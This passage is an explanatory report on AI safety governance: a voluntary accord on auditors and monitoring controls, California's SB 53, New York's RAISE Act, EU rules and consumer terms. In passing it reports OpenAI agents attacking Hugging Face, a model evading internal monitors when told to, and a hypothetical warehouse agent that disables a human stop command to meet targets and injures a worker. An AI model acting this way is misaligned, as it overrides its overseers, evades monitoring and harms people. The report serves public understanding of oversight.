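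*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) sets out the four steps. The accord included no dates, but on 3 December the companies agreed on dates with the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them.

| Step | Date |
|---|---|
| Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from hacking into other systems | Announce a roadmap by 31 December 2026 and have minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
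| An internal team that checks whether the controls work and the company fixes any problems | Form it by 31 December 2026 |
| An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
| An independent board committee that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

This design is sensible on paper and resembles the one Gomez and colleagues describe. A finding can pass from the people who run a control to a second team, then to an outsider, and then to directors who can demand a fix.

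The accord creates no legal duty or penalty, so no one can make a company follow it. Trump called it "morally binding". Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) also reports that the companies already did some of what it covers or had promised to. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force, which can ask the companies about their progress and embarrass one that falls behind.

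The steps are also loosely worded. A company must hire an auditor by December 31, but there is no deadline for finishing the audit. The board committee must only "aim" to meet, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Because the third step allows an "auditor or evaluator", a company could satisfy it with more model tests, without letting anyone examine its governance. The reports go to the board, and none of the four steps requires the company to publish them.

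The steps also set no qualifications for the auditor. *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), an article about what its headline calls a "giant loophole" in the deal, appears under the question "Who audits the AI auditors?" The question is a good one, although Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI audits and would gain from a rule requiring them.

### Who has appointed an auditor

Anthropic appears to be the only signatory that has publicly named outside checkers since the signing. When it announced its pledge under the accord, it also presented its work with METR, Accenture and SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, and it was in early talks with Hugging Face. All four are evaluators in the sense used here. Anthropic hasn't announced an audit, such as a check of whether its staff follow the release procedure in its Responsible Scaling Policy.

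OpenAI has promised to let outside monitors into the company but doesn't seem to have named any. Google, Meta, SpaceX and Nvidia had not publicly named an auditor by early December either. They still had several weeks, and the accord doesn't require them to reveal whom they hire.

No signatory seems to have announced a new board committee for the accord, though some already have one they might use. Anthropic could use its safety and risk committee, which has no managers on it. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has more power than the accord requires, but it belongs to the Foundation, so OpenAI may have to explain why it counts as a committee of the company's board. Alphabet could give the job to its audit and compliance committee. At Meta and SpaceX, the members of any such committee would depend on Zuckerberg or Musk for their seats, so their independence from management would be mainly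 formal.

### The Seoul commitments and the Paris Call

In May 2024, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds.

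There was no penalty for breaking that promise either. In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues found only twelve published frameworks, so at least four of the sixteen companies had apparently not produced one. But the largest American developers did publish frameworks, which outsiders could then cite when criticizing them. The Seoul commitments probably worked as well as they did because anyone could see whether a company had published a document by the deadline. Outsiders can't easily see whether a company has hired an auditor, and they may never learn what the auditor found.

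The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November 2026. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signatories promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign.

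On audit, the Paris Call is weaker than the Joint Commitment because it lets a company decide that outside testing isn't appropriate. The promise to share alerts could be more useful to third parties if a fault in one company's model leads others to check their own.

### What staff can report, and to whom

An employee may know about a skipped test years before an auditor or a court does. Whether anyone else finds out depends on the employee's contract, the company's internal reporting channels and the law.

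Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. After Vox revealed the terms that May, OpenAI released most former staff from them. Two months later, Anthropic admitted that some of its severance agreements had also contained non-disparagement terms and promised not to enforce them. Ordinary confidentiality agreements remain in force at both companies. A former employee can usually say that a model was released too early, but may be sued for sharing test results as evidence.

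California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives some staff legal protection. A developer may not punish them, or use a contract to silence them, for reporting what they reasonably believe to be a breach of that law or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also

- provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports,
- update the person who made the report every month, and
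- pass the reports to officers and directors at least every quarter.

An employee who sues and wins can recover legal fees. If the employee shows that their report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

The protection is narrow. It covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, which leaves out contractors and most of the people who build the product. The report must go to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with authority over the employee or the power to investigate, so reports to journalists and outside evaluators aren't covered. The danger must also be catastrophic, which roughly means more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage, from one incident. An engineer who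 learns that a chatbot is encouraging users to harm themselves would more likely have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of the law to the government or a supervisor.

European protection is broader. Since August 2026, the EU's Whistleblower Directive has covered reports of breaches of the AI Act. It protects contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as employees. Companies with at least fifty workers must have an internal channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and respond within about three months. People may also report directly to a regulator, and may go public if the authorities fail to act in time or the danger is imminent. The EU's AI Office, which supervises the developers of general-purpose models, accepts anonymous reports through an online tool. But the directive takes effect through the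 national laws of member states, so it may do little for an employee in San Francisco, where much of the relevant work takes place.

### The three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. A week later, the three denied wrongdoing in an open letter. Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026) reports that they addressed it to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, Safety Advisory Group and Mission Advisory Council.

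OpenAI replied on 9 October that an investigation had found the fired employees "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that it could not do its work "without a high degree of trust". It gave no further details.

ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports both the company's account and the researchers', which centres on METR. OpenAI had asked METR to investigate how its AI agents came to attack Hugging Face that summer, and METR published a detailed report in late August. Korbak says OpenAI told him he was losing his job because of how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni worked with other companies on preserving people's ability to monitor AI systems. According to the letter, he had taken care to remove sensitive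 details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired the three researchers for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

Neither side has published the messages at issue, so an outsider can't tell who is right. OpenAI could have had a legitimate complaint. An evaluator's nondisclosure agreement doesn't entitle every employee to send the evaluator anything, and a company that has just suffered a security failure has reason to be strict. Managers may also have disliked what METR learned and found a rule to punish the people who had helped it. The Safety and Security Committee could ask for the investigation file and publish a finding, which would be more credible than a statement from either party.

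Whatever the truth, the dismissals could make OpenAI's staff more guarded. The three wrote that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak and work in ways that had been normal. Evaluators depend on employees to mention tests that nobody wrote up, and employees who aren't sure what counts as oversharing will probably say less. SB 53 might not have helped the three even if it covered their jobs, because it doesn't protect disclosures to evaluators. A company that invites evaluators in could fix this with a written rule that staff may answer evaluators' questions on all but a few listed subjects.

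### Do voluntary checks lead to law or delay it?

Supporters of the Joint Commitment can point to the history of financial audits. Most companies on the New York Stock Exchange already hired auditors before Congress made audits compulsory in the 1930s, so lawmakers could copy an existing practice, and there were enough accountants to carry it out. AI developers' safety frameworks went from voluntary promise to legal requirement much faster. Companies promised them in Seoul in 2024, and SB 53 made them compulsory for large developers the following year. The Joint Commitment itself says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations". Amodei called it only "a start", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

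Critics think a voluntary accord lets politicians treat the problem as solved. Trump opposes federal legislation on AI, and his adviser David Sacks presented the accord as proof that companies were "accepting responsibility". In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball describes the accord as a stopgap and quotes Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, who wants "robust legal liability" and regulation because the American people bear the consequences of developers' unsafe decisions.

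The plans for an industry standards body support the critics. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American stockbrokers. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the three companies first wanted federal oversight but later planned to go ahead on their own. According to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, they hoped to launch the body by early 2027 without a government role. FINRA is also private, but most brokers must belong to it by law, it can fine or expel them, and a federal agency supervises it. Without a similar legal requirement, an AI developer could leave the new body if it disliked a ruling.

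The history of financial auditing partly supports both sides. Companies' own practices shaped the audit laws of the 1930s, but Congress passed those laws only after the crash of 1929. It created a regulator for auditors only after the 2001 collapse of the energy company Enron, whose auditor had earned more from consulting for the company than from auditing it. Voluntary checks may therefore influence a law's content more than its timing. SB 53 is an encouraging exception, since California passed it without waiting for a catastrophe.

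### Questions to ask about an audit

By January 2027, several developers will probably announce that an independent auditor has looked at their safety controls. The answers to these questions would show how much assurance that provides.

- **Who hired the auditor, and who can dismiss it?** A committee of independent directors is a better answer than the managers whose work the auditor checks.
- **What other business do the two companies do together?** An auditor that also earns money from the developer's products has a reason to stay on good terms.
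- **Did the auditor examine the model, the systems around it or the company's decisions?** Evidence about one of these is not evidence about the others.
- **What standard did the auditor use?** If the developer wrote it, the date of its last change matters, as Anthropic's revision eight days before the launch of Claude Opus 4 showed.
- **Who picked the sample?** An auditor who chooses fifty alerts from the full log learns more than one who receives fifty from the company.
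- **Could the auditor speak to staff without their managers?** Employees also need a written assurance that the company won't punish them for answering.
- **Who could change the report before the board saw it?** If the company removed anything from the public version, the auditor should be free to disclose that, as METR was.
- **What did the company fix, and by when?** A real audit usually finds faults, and a later check should confirm that the company has repaired them.

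## What the law requires developers to report and publish

Companies that signed the White House accord can withdraw from it, but some disclosure is already compulsory for the largest developers. The European Union's AI Act has applied to them since August 2025 and California's SB 53 since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. All three laws mainly require developers to document information and report it, and none requires government approval before a release.

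### California's SB 53

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to companies that train a "frontier model", meaning a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Most of the duties fall on "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX all earn far more than that.

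Outsiders can seldom check whether a model meets the computing threshold, because developers rarely publish how much computing power they used to train it. A company that found a way to train with less computing power could also build a very capable model below the threshold. California's Department of Technology must therefore review the definitions every year, starting by January 2027, but only the legislature can change them.

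SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and to "implement" and "comply with" it. The framework has to cover ten subjects, including the company's danger thresholds, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors and the risks from models it uses only internally. The law leaves the choice of thresholds and safeguards to the company, but the state can fine the company for ignoring the ones it publishes, which no one could do when these policies were voluntary.

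If the company makes a material change to its framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. It could therefore relax a rule, release a model under the relaxed rule and justify the change almost a month later.

The framework must cover only catastrophic risks. An incident counts as catastrophic only if it both causes more than fifty casualties or over a billion dollars in damage and involves a model that helps with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evades control. If a model gave slightly wrong dosing advice to a million patients, the incident would not qualify, however many of them were hurt.

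A developer must also publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report gives basic facts such as the model's intended uses, any restrictions, and a way for the public to contact the company. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, how far outside evaluators took part, and what else they did to follow the framework. A system card can serve as the report. The company may remove trade secrets and security details, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why. It has to keep the original for five years, which gives someone who sues later a chance to ask for it.

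A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of its risk assessments for models that stay inside the company, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The law does not require a public report on these models.

#### Which accidents count

SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, and a person dies or suffers injury as a result.
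- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Only the fourth kind requires no actual harm. The developer must report an incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

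SB 53 doesn't define "loss of control", which leaves it unclear which incidents developers must report. If a chatbot talks a user into harming himself, the developer can argue that it never lost control of the model, which was answering messages normally. An agent that breaks out of a test and damages someone's computers may also fall outside the reporting requirement if nobody is hurt. The Hugging Face attack raised this problem in practice.

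#### Penalties

Only the attorney general can sue, and the penalty is up to $1 million per violation. A large developer can face this penalty for failing to publish a required document, failing to report an incident, breaking its own framework, or making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its compliance. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt. Smaller frontier developers have some of the same duties, but the penalty clause doesn't cover them.

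An earlier version of the bill was stricter. Late amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, limited some categories of incident to those that cause harm, and made risk assessments of internal models non-public (Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, 2025).

California added two companion laws to SB 53 in 2026. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed them on 9 September. SB 813 sets criteria for designating independent organisations that verify AI systems, and AB 1405 requires a state registry of AI auditors by 2029. Neither law gives the public a new document yet.

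### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature first passed a bill tougher than California's SB 53. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It would also have allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes, and much of the final text comes from SB 53, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. She signed that version on 27 March 2026, according to a law firm's alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

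The final text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, uses California's definitions of a frontier model, a large developer and a critical safety incident. The main differences are these:

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| In force | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from concluding that it happened, or from learning enough to reasonably believe so |
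| What the framework describes | How the company "approaches" each subject | "In detail", how the company "handles" each subject |
| Summaries of internal risks | Quarterly, or on a reasonable schedule the company chooses | Quarterly, or on a schedule the state agrees to |
| Registration | None | A disclosure statement, renewed at least every two years |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |

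New York also has a dedicated office within its Department of Financial Services that can write rules under the Act. The office could, for example, try to define "in detail", which would make it harder for a company to comply with generalities alone. The large developers fund the office through a yearly assessment, so it doesn't compete with other state programs for money.

The disclosure statement must name three contacts for official inquiries. A privately held developer such as OpenAI must also list every owner of 5% or more. A large developer without a current statement may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, unless an exception in the Act applies.

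New York is still setting up its oversight of the RAISE Act, and the 72-hour reporting deadline will achieve little unless the state has staff with time to read the reports. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reported the office's first full-time appointment in September. Registration opened on 10 November, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). A week later the state's attorney general, Letitia James, announced a unit to enforce the act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Chip Dispatch also reports that Illinois has its own law, SB 315, which starts in 2027.

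### The European Union's AI Act

EU law addresses ordinary harms as well as catastrophes. Any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must keep technical documentation for regulators and provide businesses that build on the model with the information they need. It must also have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the material used to train the model.

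Developers of models with "systemic risk" have stricter duties. The Act presumes this risk when training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and the European Commission can designate other models. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the threshold or of learning that it will. It must test the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". The death or serious injury of one person counts as a serious incident.

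The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, turns these duties into more detailed steps. Signing is voluntary, but a company that follows the Code can use it to show that it complies with the Act, while other companies have to show compliance in some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, citing legal uncertainty, but must still comply with the Act.

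Signatories to the Code give the AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model with systemic risk. A template that METR (2025) based mainly on the Code's safety chapter shows what a framework contains, including how a company decides whether a risk is acceptable and when it expects its models to reach higher risk tiers. The public may get only a summary. OpenAI, for example, describes its *Frontier Governance Framework* as the public summary of its European safety framework. That document makes OpenAI Ireland Limited responsible for complying with the Code, so a complaint in Europe may need to name a different company than a complaint in the United States would.

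The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model, require fixes and have a model withdrawn from the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with €30 billion in revenue could be fined up to €900 million, compared with $1 million in California. As of early December, the Commission doesn't appear to have fined any developer under the model rules. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

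In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments to simplify the Act. They would mainly delay the deadlines for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and would not postpone enforcement against model developers.

### Can Washington override the states?

President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws on 11 December 2025. *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), an analysis by the law firm DWT, explains that the order directs federal agencies to challenge state laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard". The government's main tools are Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to states' federal broadband funding.

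An executive order can't repeal a state law. Congress has to override it with a federal law (pre-emption), or a court has to find that it conflicts with federal law or the Constitution. Congress has been reluctant to override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing them from a budget bill. Governor Hochul signed New York's final RAISE Act after the executive order, and the state has kept preparing to enforce it.

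Both state laws allow for federal rules. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. Each state can also let developers report incidents under a federal standard instead of its own, if the federal standard is about as strict or stricter, though New York would still require copies of the reports.

Developers would mostly prefer one national law to several state laws. OpenAI supported both of California's September bills while urging Congress to adopt "mandatory, capability-based" safety requirements for the whole country. A national law could be stronger than SB 53 or much weaker, so its effect on people outside the companies would depend on what replaced the state duties.

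### One injury and its deadlines

Suppose a large developer sells an AI agent that runs warehouse machinery. On Monday 1 March 2027, a supervisor in Lyon tells the agent to stop a conveyor belt. The agent disables the stop command to meet its delivery targets, and the belt crushes a worker's hand. At 9 a.m. on Tuesday, the warehouse sends the developer logs that clearly show what happened.

The developer has signed the European Code, and the underlying model exceeds every computing threshold. The developer is based in California and also sells the agent in New York. Neither state's definition of an incident depends on where the injury took place, so all three sets of rules apply.

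| Report | Due | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent warning under both state laws, if the fault could soon kill or seriously injure someone else | Wednesday 3 March, 9 a.m. | Police, a safety agency or another suitable authority |
| New York incident report | Friday 5 March, 9 a.m. | The AI office in the Department of Financial Services |
| California incident report | Wednesday 17 March | The Office of Emergency Services |
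| First European report | Wednesday 17 March | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| European progress reports | At least every four weeks until the company resolves the incident | The same |
| Final European report | Within 60 days of resolving it | The same |

If the worker died, the first European report would be due on 12 March, since the Code allows 10 days for a death and 15 for a serious injury. The two states' deadlines would stay the same. The European dates come from the Code, so a company that hasn't signed it, such as Meta, has only the Act's duty to report without undue delay.

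A slower company might say on Tuesday that the logs were unclear and take two weeks to investigate. In California, it could argue that it discovered the incident only when the investigation ended on 16 March, which would give it until 31 March to report. That argument is harder to make in New York, where the 72 hours start once the company has enough facts to form a reasonable belief that an incident occurred.

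The injured worker doesn't get a copy of any of these reports. Both states exempt them from public records requests and publish only anonymised totals, starting in January 2027 in California and January 2028 in New York. The accident in Lyon would probably first appear in the totals due at the start of 2028. The worker would have to learn the details from his employer, the company or a court case.

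If the agent had simply misread a sensor and started the belt at the wrong moment, the worker's injury would be just as bad. But it would be hard to call that a loss of control, so the developer might not have to report it to either state. The developer would still have to consider reporting it in the EU, because the EU's definition depends on the harm and on whether the AI caused it.

### The Midas Project's complaint about Astra

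The public can't see incident reports, but it can compare a company's framework with what the company publishes at a launch. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, made this comparison for OpenAI's models in September 2026 and concluded that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times that year (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It sets out tiers from 1 to 3 for all of these except manipulation. Yet OpenAI assigned no tiers when it released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. The system cards for these releases instead used OpenAI's older *Preparedness Framework*, which has no separate category for loss of control.

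Whether this broke the law depends on what OpenAI promised, and the wording of the OpenAI framework varies from one sentence to the next:

| Wording | How far it supports the complaint |
|---|---|
| OpenAI estimates risks "where appropriate and practicable using risk tiers" | Weakly, since OpenAI can say that a tier wasn't practicable |
| "Currently, we estimate the severity and probability of harm" for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control | Fairly well, though it describes a practice that could change |
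| Before deployment, models "undergo a suite of scalable evaluations" meant to indicate whether they have reached a new tier | Strongly, because it has no exception for the models the framework covers |
| OpenAI will "publish details of these assessments" in system cards or elsewhere at launch | Strongly on publishing something, weakly on publishing a tier |

In its framework, OpenAI does not plainly promise to publish a tier for every model in every category, so the complaint is stronger if it concerns the missing assessment rather than the missing tier. SB 53 requires a large developer to summarise, at release, the catastrophic risk assessments it carried out under its framework and their results. If OpenAI assessed Astra for loss of control under the framework, it had to publish a summary. If it did not carry out that assessment, it seems to have skipped a step that it described as happening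 before deployment.

OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident" in its compliance and that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach. It said the newer document shows how its practices fit particular legal requirements. This answer is incomplete, because the newer document identifies the *Frontier Governance Framework* as OpenAI's framework for the purposes of SB 53.

OpenAI has a better defence, which is that it could argue it did assess loss of control, under another name. Astra's system card describes tests of sabotage and of whether the model could evade monitoring, and OpenAI had required an alignment evaluation before wider use inside the company. For cyberattacks, readers lose very little information from the missing tier, because OpenAI had already rated Astra "Critical", which is defined in nearly the same way as Tier 3.

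For loss of control, readers would have learned something new from the tier. Tier 1 covers a model that deceives people only in narrow situations when testers push it to. A Tier 2 model can reliably evade detection across many kinds of test, including monitoring of its written reasoning. Astra could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when told to, so a reader might reasonably want to know whether OpenAI considered it Tier 1 or Tier 2. OpenAI's framework calls most of these tiers "exploratory", which would help OpenAI's legal defense.

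The Midas Project had made a similar complaint in February about GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model OpenAI rated High for hacking ability. It argued that the rating should have triggered safeguards against the model acting on its own. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were required only if the model could also work independently for long periods, and that this one could not. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI called its wording "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify the rule in the safety report it published with the model, which means it was explaining the rule while applying it.

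California does not seem to have responded publicly to the September complaint. According to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), Rob Bonta was already investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and watching the industry's compliance more generally. He served the subpoena on 29 September and sued OpenAI on 15 November. But the title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53, and its opening pages concern cyberattacks during testing, not missing risk tiers.

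If the state proved three violations of SB 53, OpenAI would owe at most $3 million. The same violations could cost it $7 million under New York's penalty scale. The Midas Project can't bring the case itself.

Anyone can repeat this check on another developer. For each definite step in the framework, the system card should contain either a result or an explanation of what the company removed and why. If it contains neither, the gap is worth raising with the company first, since it may have published the result elsewhere.

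### Why vague promises are safer

SB 53 requires companies to follow the rules they set for themselves, which gives them a reason to promise less. "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are," Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Fortune.

Suppose two developers release models that each answer 7% of a set of dangerous questions. The first developer promised in its framework not to release a model that answered more than 5%, while the second promised only "appropriate" safeguards. Only the first has clearly broken the law, although the second's model is no safer. The first developer's lawyers will probably recommend similarly vague wording the next year.

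In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, The Midas Project objects that companies are writing the "standards they're graded against" and calls those standards largely inadequate. The group's own complaint about Astra illustrates the difficulty, because OpenAI's best defense against that complaint is the phrase "where appropriate and practicable".

The incentive to write vaguely has limits. A $1 million fine is trivial for these companies, so fear of it can't explain much about how they write their frameworks. Bad publicity and lawsuits probably worry them more, and a framework with no definite promises would also attract criticism. The ban on misleading statements also makes it risky for a company to sound stricter in public than its framework is. Still, SB 53 doesn't reward companies for being specific.

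Defenders of flexible standards argue that nobody knows enough to write good fixed ones. thezvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint* quotes OpenAI's argument that AI is advancing rapidly and that governance must be "capable of evolving alongside the technology". A legislature that had mandated specific tests in 2024 might now be forcing companies to run tests that every model passes. Newsom made a related argument when he vetoed a broader bill that year, objecting that it based strict standards on a model's size without adequately considering whether people were using the model in high-risk settings. SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations has the same weakness, since it measures how much computing a company used rather than what the model can do.

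This is a good argument against putting technical details in a statute, but a less convincing one for letting companies write the standard, because a regulator can also revise its rules. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes that federal agencies set standards based on the industry's best practices and hold companies to them. OpenAI doesn't defend pure self-regulation either. Its proposal for a federal law calls for decisions about frontier risks to be made "through representative government, not by private companies acting alone".

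A regulator would need staff who understand the tests, and companies could lobby it or hire away its best people. Rules that differ between states are also a drawback, which is why the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed California's auditing bills. But a standard written outside the company would at least remove the advantage of making vague promises.

California may be moving that way. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, reported the governor's instruction to state agencies on 18 September. The agencies made their recommendations two months later, and the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises them. The state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and use. Companies would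 have to report more kinds of incident, and the state could order them to shut down a dangerous model in an emergency. These are proposals, so a complaint under SB 53 still has to start from the company's own statements.

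## What developers promise their users

Regulators enforce the disclosure laws, but a user also has a contract with the developer. In it, the developer usually promises little and caps its liability at a few hundred dollars. Developers state more generous aims in documents about how their models should behave, but those documents are mostly not part of the contract.

### The consumer terms

The table covers American consumers. It draws on OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) and Google's general terms, which also apply to Gemini. ConductAtlas quotes Google's liability clause.

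| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most the company will pay | 12 months' payments or $100, whichever is greater | Six months' payments or $100, whichever is greater | 12 months' fees or $200, whichever is greater |
| Promise about quality | None ("as is") | None ("as is") | Reasonable skill and care |
| Where disputes go | Private arbitration, unless the user opts out within 30 days | Courts in San Francisco | Courts in Santa Clara County, California |
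| Training on chats | Yes, unless the user opts out | Yes, unless the user opts out | Yes, unless the user turns off an activity setting |
| Notice before a service ends | Yes, with a refund of unused prepayments | Anthropic will "strive" to give it | Reasonable notice |
| Grounds for suspension | Breach, legal need or risk of harm | Breach or legal need, without notice | Breach, legal need or harm |
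| Appeal | Through customer support | Through the support centre | Through an online form |

Anthropic can also end a paid subscription for any other reason if it refunds the unused part.

In arbitration, a private arbitrator decides the case instead of a judge or jury. Before starting arbitration, OpenAI's users must send the company a notice and allow 60 days for an informal settlement. They can't join a class action. But if 25 or more people with similar claims use the same lawyers, the arbitration service handles the claims in batches of up to 50. Users can opt out of arbitration by submitting an online form within 30 days of opening an account. Those who miss the deadline can still go to a small claims court.

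Anthropic's consumer users keep the right to go to an ordinary court, but they must indemnify the company, which means covering its costs if someone sues over their use of Claude. If a man used Claude to write false accusations about a neighbour and the neighbour sued Anthropic, the company could try to recover its costs from him. OpenAI asks only businesses and organisations to indemnify it.

X, the social network that offers Grok, similarly limits its liability to users. CryptoSlate's *X claims the right to share your private AI chats with everyone* reports that X's terms, effective January 2026, set a $100 maximum and treat prompts as user content. xAI has separate terms for people who use Grok outside X.

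Anthropic keeps chats for five years if the user allows training and for 30 days if not, according to its explanation of its policy change. Anyone planning a complaint may want to save their own copy first. Opting out doesn't cover conversations that Anthropic flags for safety review or that the user rates, so a user who clicks thumbs-down on a harmful answer lets Anthropic store the conversation and train on it.

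### A $10,000 mistake

Suppose a woman in California has paid $20 a month for two years to use a chatbot. A storm damages her roof, so she uploads her insurance policy and asks how long she has to file a claim. The chatbot answers that she has a year, but the policy allows 60 days. She files on day 90 and loses a $10,000 payout.

| Developer | Calculation | Most she could recover | Share of her loss | Most a free user could recover |
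|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 12 × $20 = $240, which exceeds $100 | $240 | 2.4% | $100 |
| Anthropic | 6 × $20 = $120, which exceeds $100 | $120 | 1.2% | $100 |
| Google | 12 × $20 = $240, which exceeds $200 | $240 | 2.4% | $200 |

She would probably get less than this, and perhaps nothing. She would first have to show that the company owed her something, and both OpenAI and Anthropic tell users to check answers before relying on them. A lost insurance payout may also count as an indirect loss, which both companies exclude. Anthropic's clause is odd because it also excludes direct losses, then caps whatever is left.

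Other mistakes could leave her in a weaker position. If an AI agent had spent the $10,000 on the wrong flights, OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) would make her responsible for the purchase. If she had lost the money on shares, Anthropic could reply that she broke its contract, which forbids consumers from relying on Claude to buy or sell securities.

The companies have a reasonable case for some limit on their liability. A developer that answers billions of questions can't insure every answer for $20 a month, and a customer who wants that protection can pay a lawyer. But a limit that stays the same however careless the company was is harder to defend. Google's limit doesn't apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct. OpenAI and Anthropic make no such exception for American consumers, and say only that their limits apply as far as the law allows.

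### Laws that can override the contract

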